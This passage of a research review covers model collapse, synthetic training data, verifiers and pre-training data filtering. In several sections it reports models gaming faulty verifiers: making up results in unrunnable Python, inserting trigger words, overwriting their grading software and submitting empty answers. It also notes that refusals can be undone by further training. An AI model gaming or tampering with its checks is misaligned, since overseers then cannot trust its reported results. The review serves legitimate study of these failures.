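Real data protect against drift, but their distribution may not match the truth. If two-thirds of the human-written pages about the footbridge give 1931, the model converges on giving 1931 two-thirds of the time. The paper also proves that if the real data always come from the same unrepresentative selection, the model converges on that selection. It approaches the intended distribution only if the developer gradually corrects the bias. Whoever selects the real data therefore still decides what the model converges on.

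Developers also train models on text from other companies' models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) treats models as a network in which some learn from others. Whether a model collapses depends on the network's structure. A model can train entirely on synthetic text and remain stable if the model that wrote the text learns only from stable sources. But a model collapses in the long run if it trains on text from models that have no stable source.

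### Settings that speed up the loss

Sampling error alone would narrow a model slowly if it trained on large amounts of text, but self-training can narrow a model within a few rounds. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) trace much of this narrowing to ordinary training settings. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, trained it on its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds. The entropy of its answers, a measure of how varied its word choices are, fell by 60% between the first and fifth sets of answers.

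In theory, this needn't happen. If a model trains once on exact samples from its own distribution, the expected update is zero, because the pushes towards different answers cancel on average. The researchers' standard loop differed in two ways. It trained on each answer twice, which caused most of the narrowing. It also used top-p sampling, a common setting that here kept only the most likely words that together had 95% of the probability. Whenever one word had at least 95% by itself, the model always chose it, which was the case for 73% of words at the start and 90% after five rounds. When the researchers removed both features, the entropy stayed flat, although they ran this version only once.

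The model's accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. But accuracy on the 20% of answers it was most confident about fell from 86.7% to 80.0%, so someone who trusted only its confident answers would see more errors.

Another remedy changes the loss function used in training. In *ForTIFAI* (2025, published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026), Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues observe that models predict text they generated more confidently than new text. Their method therefore excludes from the loss any word to which the model already gives a probability above 0.9.

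The researchers tested it on two models with about 1 billion weights each, over six stages. At every stage, the latest model rewrote all the earlier text, and they added a fixed amount of new human-written text. The share of text that no model had rewritten fell from 100% to about 15%. To test memory for facts, they checked whether the model gave a true continuation of a passage a higher probability than a false one. Guessing would score 50%, and they counted a score below 75% on the oldest text as failure.

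With the usual penalty, the Llama model failed between the first and second rewriting. With the new one, it lasted about three rewritings. The paper's headline figure, that the method tolerates 2.3 times as much synthetic data, comes from this test, but the paper's conclusion gives 1.7. The advantage was smaller in other tests. When the Llama model trained on Wikipedia text, its scores for grammar and common sense fell by about 12 to 13 points over the six stages with either penalty. With the new penalty, the scores mostly started higher and stayed slightly ahead.

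### Generated text in pre-training

These loops are much smaller than commercial pre-training. The largest test of generated text among these studies is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, most of them at Meta, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights on as many as 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web pages with three kinds of text written by Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-weight model: web pages rewritten in clear prose, web pages turned into questions and answers, and new textbook chapters on topics taken from web pages.

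| Training text | Result compared with web pages alone |
|---|---|
| Only rewritten pages | Not significantly better |
| One-third rewritten pages, two-thirds web pages | Reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster with large amounts of data |
| Only textbook chapters | Clearly worse |
| Two-thirds textbook chapters, one-third web pages | Worse |
| One-third textbook chapters, two-thirds web pages | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

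Loss here is the average −log *p* penalty on texts the models hadn't trained on. The best share of rewritten pages was usually around 30%. A high share of synthetic text hurt larger models more. Generators with more than about 8 billion weights didn't necessarily write better training text.

The two kinds of text probably differ because a rewritten page still carries information from its source. A textbook chapter gets its topic from a web page, but most of its content comes from the generator's weights, so anything the generator doesn't know is missing. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues see signs of model collapse in the results for textbook mixtures but not for rewritten pages.

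The study compares rewritten pages with unfiltered web pages, which favours rewriting. Some of the gain probably comes from cleaning up bad text, which a filter could also do. The study also covers only one round of rewriting, so it can't show what happens when a later model rewrites the rewritten pages. Average loss is a poor measure of whether rare facts are kept, because it would hardly change if the rewriting dropped the footbridge's year from a page.

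The study found that loss rose when words that were frequent in the test texts were rare or absent in the training text. None of the training sets covered all of those words. Web pages covered the most but didn't give the best results. So variety helps, but a developer may reasonably give up some of it for clearer text.

In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) conclude that up to 20% synthetic data is safe and that damage accelerates beyond 30%. They fine-tuned models with 410 million to 12 billion weights on five tasks, with synthetic shares from 0% to 50%. Performance stayed within 3% of the starting level up to a 20% share, and fell by 8% to 15% beyond 30%, even in the larger models.

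This rule deserves little weight. The study covers fine-tuning on unchecked outputs, so it provides no direct evidence about pre-training or about outputs that a verifier has filtered. Adding synthetic examples also meant using fewer real ones, which could explain part of the decline. The paper also contains mistakes that make its other claims harder to trust. It describes Shumailov and colleagues' work as a study of image generation, although that work's main experiment used a language model. It reports that the models' confidence became unreliable two to three generations before their accuracy dropped, but its experiments ran for at most three generations. Sumit and colleagues tested a similar idea and found support for it in only one of three runs.

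### Has a deployed model collapsed?

None of these studies documents collapse in a deployed commercial model, though none was designed to look for it. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues describe catastrophic failures as "not yet widespread". Users would notice a severe case, such as a chatbot answering questions about churches with lists of jackrabbits. Commercial models have improved on most tests while AI text has spread across the web. Developers can also keep their old crawls, which makes their situation closer to Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment than to a closed loop.

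Early collapse is much harder to rule out. A model could lose thousands of obscure facts while its average scores rise because it got better at mathematics and programming. Researchers could check for this by asking successive versions of a model the same questions about obscure facts. But even a clear decline would be difficult to attribute to synthetic text, because developers also change the model's size, the filters and the post-training between versions. They rarely publish enough about the training text for outsiders to separate these causes.

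## What does a model converge to when its outputs are checked before reuse?

Most of the collapse experiments reused everything the model wrote. Developers usually check generated text first and discard what fails. This can prevent collapse and even make the next model better than the one that wrote the text. But after many rounds, the model ends up close to whatever the verifier accepts most readily, which may not be true.

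### A verifier that answers only yes or no

A model generates outputs, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the developer trains the next model on the accepted ones. The new model then generates the next batch.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed this cycle for linear regression, where a model estimates a list of numbers θ from noisy examples. Each example pairs an input *x* with an output *y*, which equals *x*·θ plus random noise. The verifier has a centre of belief, *c*, which is its own version of θ. Its bias is the distance between *c* and θ. It accepts an example if

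|*y* − *x*·*c*| ≤ *r*‖*x*‖ + *s*

In other words, the output has to be close to the one that *c* predicts. Here ‖*x*‖ is the size of the input, *s* allows for noise, and *r* sets the strictness, with a smaller *r* rejecting more outputs. The paper assumes that θ lies within a distance *r* of *c*. The developer gets only a yes or no for each example and never sees *c* or *r*. A human rater is a similar kind of checker, since people can often say whether an answer looks right without writing down everything they know.

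The first theorem covers a single round. Rejecting outlying outputs makes the next estimate less variable but also pulls it towards *c*. The new model is more accurate than the old one if the verifier has a small enough bias and accepts enough examples.

The second theorem covers many rounds. Apart from sampling noise, the distance between the model and *c* shrinks by at least a fixed factor each round. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the noise vanishes and the model converges to *c*, which matches the truth only if the verifier has no bias. The verifier's strictness affects only how fast the model converges.

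### A worked example

Suppose the model estimates a number whose true value is 10. The verifier accepts values from 7.5 to 11.5, a range centred on 9.5. The model starts with an estimate of 12 and generates values in a bell curve around its estimate, with a standard deviation of 1. Samples are unlimited, so there is no sampling error.

In the first round, the verifier rejects everything above 11.5, which is 69% of the values. The average of the rest is about 10.9, and this becomes the new estimate. In general, if *m* is the current estimate and the verifier accepts values from *a* to *b*, the next estimate is

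*m* − [φ(*b* − *m*) − φ(*a* − *m*)] / [Φ(*b* − *m*) − Φ(*a* − *m*)]

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point.

| Rounds completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 12.0 | 10.9 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| Distance from the truth | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
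| Share of the model's values accepted | 31% | 74% | 86% | 90% | 93% | 94% | 95% | 95% |

After four rounds the estimate is almost exactly right, but the verifier still rejects more high values than low ones, so the average keeps falling. The estimate stops moving at 9.5, where the verifier rejects as many high values as low ones. The verifier would have accepted the value 10 in every round. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that rate would see no sign that the model had started to get worse.

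A stricter verifier that accepts only values from 8.5 to 10.5 moves the model from 12 to 10.1, then 9.7, then 9.5. The model reaches the same value faster than with the original verifier, even though the stricter one accepts only 7% of the first batch. With the original verifier, any model that starts between 9.5 and about 10.07 gets worse in the first round. For example, one that starts at exactly 10 moves to 9.9.

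If the verifier sets only an upper limit, the estimate has no centre to converge to, and Yi and colleagues prove that it eventually falls below any given level. Something similar might happen with a judge that marks down long answers but never short ones.

### Handwritten digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues also tried the cycle on neural networks. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own images. The verifier was a network trained to tell real digits from generated ones, and each round they kept the 10% of images of each digit that it rated most realistic. They measured image quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower scores are better. The best model reached 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without a verifier, the images became much worse.

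The generator was trained on only 500 real digits, but the best verifier was trained on all 60,000, so most of the new information probably came from the verifier. With verifiers trained on fewer images, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. When the generator started with all 60,000 images, checking kept it from getting worse but no longer improved the FID.

A second measure, how well the model accounts for real images it hasn't seen, fits the worked example better. This score improved for 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened, even as the FID kept improving. The verifier selected for realistic appearance, so the model got better at that and worse at something the verifier didn't measure.

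The language experiment used SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million weights. The model was first fine-tuned on an eighth of a set of news articles with summaries. It then summarised the training articles, and the verifier kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. Over 15 rounds, the test score rose and then levelled off. Without the verifier, the score fluctuated around its starting level.

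The experiment shows the early gain and the plateau, but it doesn't test whether a biased verifier pulls a language model away from the truth, because this verifier had the human summaries as an answer key. Word overlap is also a weak check on facts, since a summary with the wrong date can share every other word with a correct summary.

The theorems don't cover language models. The regression has one true θ and one fixed centre, while a language model has to get millions of separate facts right, and a verifier may be well informed about some and badly informed about others. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that a single true model may not exist for language. Selection still seems likely to pull a language model towards the selector, but the model may not pass smoothly through the truth on the way.

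### How many errors can a verifier let through?

The years 1931 and 1934 are separate answers, and a model can't settle the footbridge's date by averaging them. For questions like this, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, offer a more suitable theory, in which every output is simply right or wrong. Suppose a model is wrong with probability *p*, and the verifier keeps a share φ of its right answers and a share ψ of its wrong ones (φ here is unrelated to the bell curve). The kept answers are mostly right if (1 − *p*)φ is greater than *p*ψ, which means

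*p* < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

For a question with two possible labels and unlimited data, the next model is provably always right if *p*, the share of wrong labels before checking, is below a limit set by the verifier, and always wrong if *p* is above it. A verifier that keeps 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a limit of 75%, so a verifier can be quite poor and still work. Without a verifier, the limit is 50%.

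One test of this used a small network that computes eigenvalues, characteristic numbers of a matrix. The network was right 20% of the time. When it generated 50 candidate answers, at least one was right 60% of the time, but its most probable candidate was right only 19% of the time. A verifier can therefore find good answers that the model can't pick out itself. A new network trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the original, while perfect checking almost doubled the accuracy. The new network overtook the original once the verifier's limit reached about 65%. The theory predicts that point near 80%, the original's error rate, so the formula is only a rough guide here, perhaps because slightly wrong eigenvalues are still useful for training.

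A better model isn't necessarily a better verifier. Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 write news summaries and kept those to which a fine-tuned Llama-3 assigned the highest probability. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but its selection worked about as well as picking at random. Llama-2's own selection worked better, probably because the summaries it selected were easy for it to learn from.

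When the cycle repeats, small differences in acceptance rates compound. Suppose each new model reproduces the mix of answers that the verifier accepted. If the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the odds of a right answer triple every round. A model that starts at 10% right answers reaches 25%, 50%, 75% and then 90% over four rounds.

That assumes the verifier accepts every wrong answer equally often. If it accepts the correct year, 1934, in 90% of cases but the wrong year, 1931, in 95%, perhaps because several travel sites give 1931, then the odds of the model answering 1931 rather than 1934 rise by about 5.6% each round. Starting from an even split, 1931 reaches a share of about 90% after 40 rounds, even though the verifier usually accepts 1934.

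### When people choose what they like

The same arithmetic applies when people select the outputs they like. Image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures for each request, and users mostly keep and share their favourite. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models this as a choice among *K* outputs, where the chance of picking an output is proportional to *e* raised to its reward, a measure of how much people like it. The paper proves that if each model trains only on the chosen outputs, the average reward rises to the maximum and its variance goes to zero.

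Suppose a model writes answers in two styles equally often, and people slightly prefer the first, which has a reward 1 higher. Given one answer in each style, they pick the first 73% of the time. If users always choose between two answers and the model is retrained on the ones they pick, the first style's share rises from 50% to 62%, 72%, 82%, 89% and 93% over five rounds. The second style eventually disappears, even though people choose it in more than a quarter of direct comparisons.

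Ferbach and colleagues showed this with a generator of small pictures in ten categories. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that a picture showed an aeroplane, the model came to produce only aeroplanes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in any category, the number of pictures in each category still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some categories than others. Mixing in real pictures kept the numbers roughly even, and the average reward still rose. Their proof that the model stays near the real data requires the curated outputs to make up less than 1/*K* of the training set, where *K* is the number of pictures users choose among. With four pictures, the limit is a quarter.

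Real data may be less protective if some users choose outputs in bad faith. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that adding a limited amount of real data was not enough to correct for hostile choices.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In RL, the verifier's verdict is the reward, so the model gets better at getting its answers accepted by any available means. This does little lasting harm if the verifier's errors are random. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a simplified version of GRPO, the final accuracy depends only on the sign of *J*, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. If *J* is positive, errors only slow the model's approach to perfect accuracy, but if *J* is negative, accuracy falls to zero. In practice, training ends before the slower models catch up.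 Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy in Rad and colleagues' programming tests was 20.8 with a clean verifier. With *J* at 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances.

Errors with a pattern are much more dangerous. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on decimal sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and planted specific faults in an otherwise perfect verifier. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write Python code that it couldn't run and to make up the result. Accuracy dropped to 0.6%, against 85.6% under a clean verifier. When the verifier accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model put the word at the start of mostly sound reasoning, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. This fault did less damage because the model could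 include the word and still solve the problem properly.

Wrong rejections were less harmful. A verifier that rejected every correct answer written in English delayed training but did not stop it, because one model switched to answering in Chinese and then learned to add.

Another of their tests resembles the off-centre verifier. They first let the verifier accept answers within a certain distance of the truth on either side, then halved the range so that it accepted errors in only one direction. The second verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models trained with it did worse, probably because it steadily pushed them to overestimate or underestimate. The initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how training will turn out.

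Using a perfect verifier on some steps helped. Using it on one step in ten was enough to make progress slow down instead of levelling off, but preventing collapse in the "python" case required using it on every second step. Even then, the model usually kept the trick and combined it with correct reasoning.

Sometimes a model can tamper with its verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe a programming experiment in which the model could overwrite the software that graded it. By the end, it cheated in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. In another study, stricter graders cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the number of tasks solved.

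Even without any cheating, a verifier can also miss a larger share of errors as the model it checks improves, because a better model makes more convincing mistakes. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had GPT-4o-mini check answers to school mathematics problems. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion weights and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found the same tendency on much harder mathematics, where three model judges all caught the weakest model's errors most easily.

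Rajput and colleagues then fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on corrections of the answers that GPT-4o-mini had rejected. The model got worse, probably because the corrections were written in another model's style, but the verifier's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3% while the true rate moved between 14% and 32%. Each experiment ran only once, but the gap is too large to be chance. Stronger verifiers accepted only 5% to 9% of wrong answers on harder problems, but one rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it also discarded correct ones.

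### What different verifiers establish

An acceptance means different things depending on who or what gives it. The table runs roughly from the strongest guarantee to the weakest.

| Verifier | What an acceptance establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement says what people meant |
| Software tests | The program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | Errors on all other inputs |
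| Experiment | The action had the measured effect in those conditions | Side effects and other conditions |
| Retrieved source | Somebody published the statement | Whether the source is right |
| Human rater | A person found the output correct or good | Anything the person doesn't know or look up |
| Model judge | A model gave the output a high grade | Mistakes that the judge would make too |

When software tests err, it is mostly by accepting incorrect programs. Gupta and Joshi report that on 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Most faulty programs that pass aren't attacks, though. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes programs that read as honest attempts but are incorrect. Training with tests that accept such programs can do surprisingly little damage.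 In one case that Gupta and Joshi cite, it inflated the training reward by about 8 points and left accuracy on other problems unchanged.

Checking outputs by experiment makes the measured result harder to fake. In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) let a 7-billion-weight model write code in simulated computer networks and trained it on the code that freed disk space. Over 12 rounds of retraining, the average space freed per run rose from about 5 to 26 gigabytes, with most of the increase in the first round. They argue that this makes the reward impossible to game, but that goes too far. A model can free disk space without doing useful work, and some runs ended because the model had damaged the system too badly to continue.

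Model judges are the least reliable check because they make many errors, which a model can learn to exploit during RL. On MATH-500, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a simple program that compared answers with a key accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. By Feng and colleagues' formula, the judge could still improve a model that was wrong up to 71% of the time, but only if the judge's errors were random. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that discovered its judge's faults during training. The model collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly into submitting empty answers.

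A judge is safer when it gives feedback than when it sets the reward. If the reward comes from a separate, checkable signal, bad feedback can waste an attempt but can't make a wrong answer earn the reward. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) used this arrangement, with a trained verifier giving the model feedback on its attempts. The model improved 30% beyond the plateau of ordinary RL.

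The ranking of verifiers also depends on the question. For the footbridge's date, the archive's record is best, and a rater who phones the archive is a better verifier than one who judges by what sounds plausible.

### Proofs as training data

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program at its core checks every step of a proof and rejects any invalid step, however convincing it looks to a reader. This is the strongest check on AI output so far. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a proof checked in Lean. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of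 the P versus NP question that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs have Lean versions.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what was intended, such as whether its definitions of 3-SAT and of running time match the usual ones. This is normally far less work than checking the proof, but it's easy to get wrong. For example, any theorem about all numbers greater than 5 and less than 3 is true, because there are no such numbers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five sets of formal problems that reported 4,833 defects, including empty statements like this one, statements that nobody could prove, and loopholes in the surrounding software. A model trained on such problems would be rewarded for valid proofs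 of statements nobody intended.

The little direct evidence on training is encouraging. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a model answered mathematics questions, and software translated its majority answer into a formal statement and tried to prove it in Lean. The answer counted as correct only if the proof succeeded. One of the three models averaged 35.40 on nine tests when trained with this method and 35.56 when trained with a real answer key, and the results were similarly close for the other two. Only 84.5% of the accepted answers were right. Since Lean doesn't accept invalid proofs, most of the errors presumably came from the translation.

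The effect of many rounds is less clear. *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) trained a model on cause-and-effect puzzles that the model had generated and exact software had checked. This helped, but the experiment covered only one round, and the paper doesn't claim to show where more rounds would lead. It predicts that progress will stop once the accepted puzzles no longer contain anything new. A proof checker has the same limit, because it can reject invalid proofs but doesn't make a model attempt different theorems.

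Lean checks only the formal part of a file. If a model adds a comment that a theorem dates from 1931, Lean ignores the comment, but a model trained on the file can learn the date along with the proof.

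## How do developers choose which texts a model learns from?

No program can check every sentence in the trillions of words used in pre-training the way Lean can check a proof, so developers select text in bulk. They use rules and small classifiers to filter pages based on what they look like and what they are about. Many of these tools copy judgements people made for other purposes, such as Reddit users' votes on links or Wikipedia editors' rankings of topics.

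### Collecting pages and removing copies

To train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, OpenAI collected web pages from links that had received at least three upvotes on Reddit, a discussion site. Reddit users upvoted what they found interesting or funny, whether or not they had checked that it was accurate. Few would have linked to pages on obscure subjects, such as a small town's footbridge.

Developers now usually start from Common Crawl and discard what they don't want. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens. Its developers blocked known malicious sites and kept only pages that a classifier confidently identified as English or Chinese, which would exclude an accurate page in Welsh. Another classifier removed "policy-prohibited data", so whoever writes the policy, whether the company or a government, has a say in what is left out of the training data.

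Removing duplicate documents involves choosing between sources. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes software that breaks each document into overlapping runs of tokens and computes a short signature from them. The software groups documents with similar signatures, then counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into another. If two documents are similar enough, it deletes the lower-ranked one. The ranking depends on the document's quality and the priority the developers gave its source.

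Suppose the town's archive and a travel site carry almost the same paragraph about the footbridge, but the archive gives the correct year, 1934, and the travel site gives 1931. The software would treat the two paragraphs as copies and keep only one. If the travel site ranks higher, the correct year is left out of the training text, even though the crawler had found it.

### Whose idea of quality?

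After removing duplicate pages, most developers score the rest for quality. For FineWeb-Edu, a popular dataset from 2024, researchers had a Llama 3 model rate web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a small classifier to predict its ratings, because running the large model on billions of pages would have cost too much.

Later developers reuse these choices. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a model whose training run outsiders can fully audit. About 80% of its text comes from the web, through FineWeb-Edu and another public dataset, DCLM-Baseline. The developers relied on the filters that the datasets' creators had already applied and added only three simple ones. For example, they kept only the roughly one quarter of FineWeb-Edu pages that scored at least 3. DCLM's classifier selects pages that resemble either answers written mostly by GPT-4 or popular posts from a Reddit forum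 where people explain things in simple terms. Auditors can therefore trace every page in the training data, but much of the selection derives from two language models and Reddit votes.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a more cautious approach. To avoid "model-induced bias", the developers cleaned most of their text with written rules, which might, for example, limit repeated lines or odd characters. They trained classifiers only for pages the rules couldn't handle, but they used labels from their own larger model to do it.

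A quality score can favour some writers over others. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) tested the kind of filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3 on articles from American high-school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas. The scores didn't track how factual a news source was. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists cultural bias among the known problems of filtering. In one of the studies it cites, Dodge and colleagues audited the web dataset C4 and found that a list of banned words disproportionately removed text by and about minority groups.

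Newer evidence suggests that some filters score AI text higher than human text. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper led by the French company PleIAs, applies the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which scores text for educational value, to several datasets. Wikipedia articles averaged 1.64 and ordinary filtered web pages 1.21, while text that models had generated from Wikipedia averaged 2.23. The samples had only 100 documents each, and the generated text consisted of questions with explained answers, a format that favors a high score. Still, a developer who ranks pages by this score may select AI text over the human text it came from.

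Developers often choose between filters by training a small model on the output of each and comparing test scores. *FLUX* (2026) reports that a model trained on text from its pipeline scored 32.14% on MMLU, a broad test with four options per question. The same amount of text from DCLM gave 31.98%, and FineWeb gave 29.88%. The gap between FLUX and DCLM is about 22 of the test's roughly 14,000 questions, which chance could easily explain. FLUX's larger advantage is that it discards less text, keeping 192 billion tokens while FineWeb kept 170 billion.

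Choosing filters by test results gives the people who wrote the tests some influence over the training text. If a filter removes pages on local history and no test includes questions about local history, the developer won't see a drop in scores.

### Mixing and rewriting

Developers then decide how much of each kind of text the model sees. The Index model's text has a Chinese-to-English ratio of 4 to 5, and 6% of it is code. OPEN-1B's developers drew on all their sources at the same rate, so the proportions depended on the sizes of other people's datasets. They also didn't remove overlap between the two web datasets, so a page that passed both sets of filters could appear twice.

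Outsiders can rarely examine how developers choose training texts. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) sets out criteria for judging what developers disclose about pre-training, including the mix of languages and subjects and whether a third party can inspect the data. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) found that several leading developers mentioned filtering out harmful text but did not say precisely what they removed or how much.

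Finally, a developer may have a model rewrite the text. In SynPro, a method from *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), a model trains until its loss on a set of reference texts stops improving. The developers then adjust the rewriting model to produce more informative text for the model in training, and have it rewrite the same documents again. What the model in training has already learned therefore influences the text it trains on next. Rewriting shouldn't add facts, so the choice of original documents still limits what the model can learn.

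### A model built from 58,698 articles

PleIAs and its university partners were unusually explicit about how they chose the source texts for SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion generated tokens. They started from 58,698 Wikipedia articles instead of a web crawl. About 50,000 came from "vital articles", a list of important topics that Wikipedia's volunteer editors maintain. The researchers added the rest to fill gaps in law, medicine and chemistry, along with some recipes and other practical pages from Wikibooks.

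The ranking by Wikipedia's editors also determines how much a model learns about each topic. SYNTH uses every section of the top 10,000 vital articles but only the opening summary of the other 40,000. The editors, who also set Wikipedia's rules on AI-written text, made the list to guide work on the encyclopedia, not to train models.

The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, write example questions and answers in about 81,000 calls. They used these to train smaller models, which then produced the dataset. One model receives a passage and randomly chosen settings, such as the difficulty and the user's expertise, and writes a question about the passage. Another receives the question, the passage and the most similar passage from elsewhere in the collection, and writes out reasoning and an answer. A model is less likely to make a mistake when it is given the passage than when it answers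 from memory, although this isn't the same as checking the finished answer.

For 20% of the questions, the right response is to refuse, correct the user or hedge. Half of these questions have a negative answer, and the rest are absurd or ambiguous. Without them, the model would be trained only on questions with confident answers and would learn to answer everything.

To test the dataset, the researchers trained three copies of a model with 600 million weights for the same number of steps, each on different text.

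| Training text | 22 multiple-choice tests | 8 open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | 42.2% | 24.3% |
| English Wikipedia | 26.1% | 10.2% |
| Educational PDFs | 25.1% | 13.5% |

Neither of the other datasets is an ordinary web crawl, though the paper presents this result as a win over filtered web data. The two other models also needed post-training to give valid multiple-choice answers, and even then they scored about as well as guessing. Their low scores may therefore reflect difficulty with the format as much as missing knowledge. The open-ended results are more convincing. Generating SYNTH took about 6,100 hours of graphics-processor time, not counting the calls to Gemini, while training the model took 843.

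The researchers also checked facts directly by asking models "What do you know about…?" for 500 topics from the original articles. They had another model split each response into single claims, and compared the claims with the article. Among claims that the article either supported or contradicted, it supported 79.3% of those from the 600-million-weight SYNTH model and 65.7% of those from Qwen3-0.6B, a model of similar size that trained on over 200 times as many tokens.

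In the paper's own results, the largest SYNTH model scored 81.7% on this measure, slightly below two competitors at 82.6% and 82.9%, so the paper is wrong to say that SYNTH models lead every size group. The largest SYNTH model leads only when claims that the article neither supports nor contradicts count against a model.

These questions also favour SYNTH, because they cover the same articles it came from. The researchers therefore repeated the test with 600 Wikipedia articles outside the collection. They compared the largest SYNTH model with OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses about as many weights per token.

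| | SYNTH, its own articles | SYNTH, other articles | OLMoE, SYNTH's articles | OLMoE, other articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 20% | 67% | 1% | 7% |
| Claims supported, when it answered | 82% | 62% | 83% | 81% |

On the other articles, the SYNTH model's answers contained fewer false claims than OLMoE's (596 against 2,459) but also far fewer true ones (960 against 10,581). SYNTH models did poorly on tests that reward broad web knowledge, such as ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The researchers acknowledge that the collection reflects the interests of English-speaking Wikipedia contributors, even though about a fifth of the generated text is in languages other than English.

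The vital articles probably don't mention the footbridge, so someone who asked a SYNTH model when the bridge opened would probably get the answer "I don't know." That is better than "1931," but it doesn't help them much.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Some developers deliberately remove a particular subject from the training data. The case for this is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge stays in its weights, and a few hundred steps of further training can often undo the refusals. Undoing them exposes much less if the model never learned the material.

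O'Brien and colleagues tested this with biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They had a Llama model extract key terms from about 24,500 relevant documents, then removed every pre-training document that contained two or more of those terms, which was 8.42% of the total. Models with 6.9 billion weights that trained on the rest scored near chance on questions about the removed topics, while their scores on other subjects didn't noticeably fall.

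On the standard set of questions, someone could score 46% just by picking the longest of the four options. To make the test fairer, the researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone.

Even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, meant to restore the knowledge, the filtered models still scored below an unfiltered model. But they could use the information when someone put it in the prompt, so Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, overstated the result when he said in a University of Oxford statement that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful text, helped against such prompts, but no defence the researchers tried withstood further training combined with a prompt that supplied the information.

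Keyword filters also remove harmless text. For the last stage of training, the researchers had a classifier review the flagged documents, and it cleared nearly half. Filtering barely changed general test scores, but such averages may not show the loss of obscure facts about ordinary biology. Some of the dangerous material also has medical uses. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep such material in a database and give its model access only when the model is working for trusted users, in which case the company would decide who counts as trusted.

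The researchers also tried replacing the removed biology text with deliberately false biology. This didn't work better than filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics. The researchers suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. The false text may also have been too inconsistent to teach them a coherent set of false beliefs.

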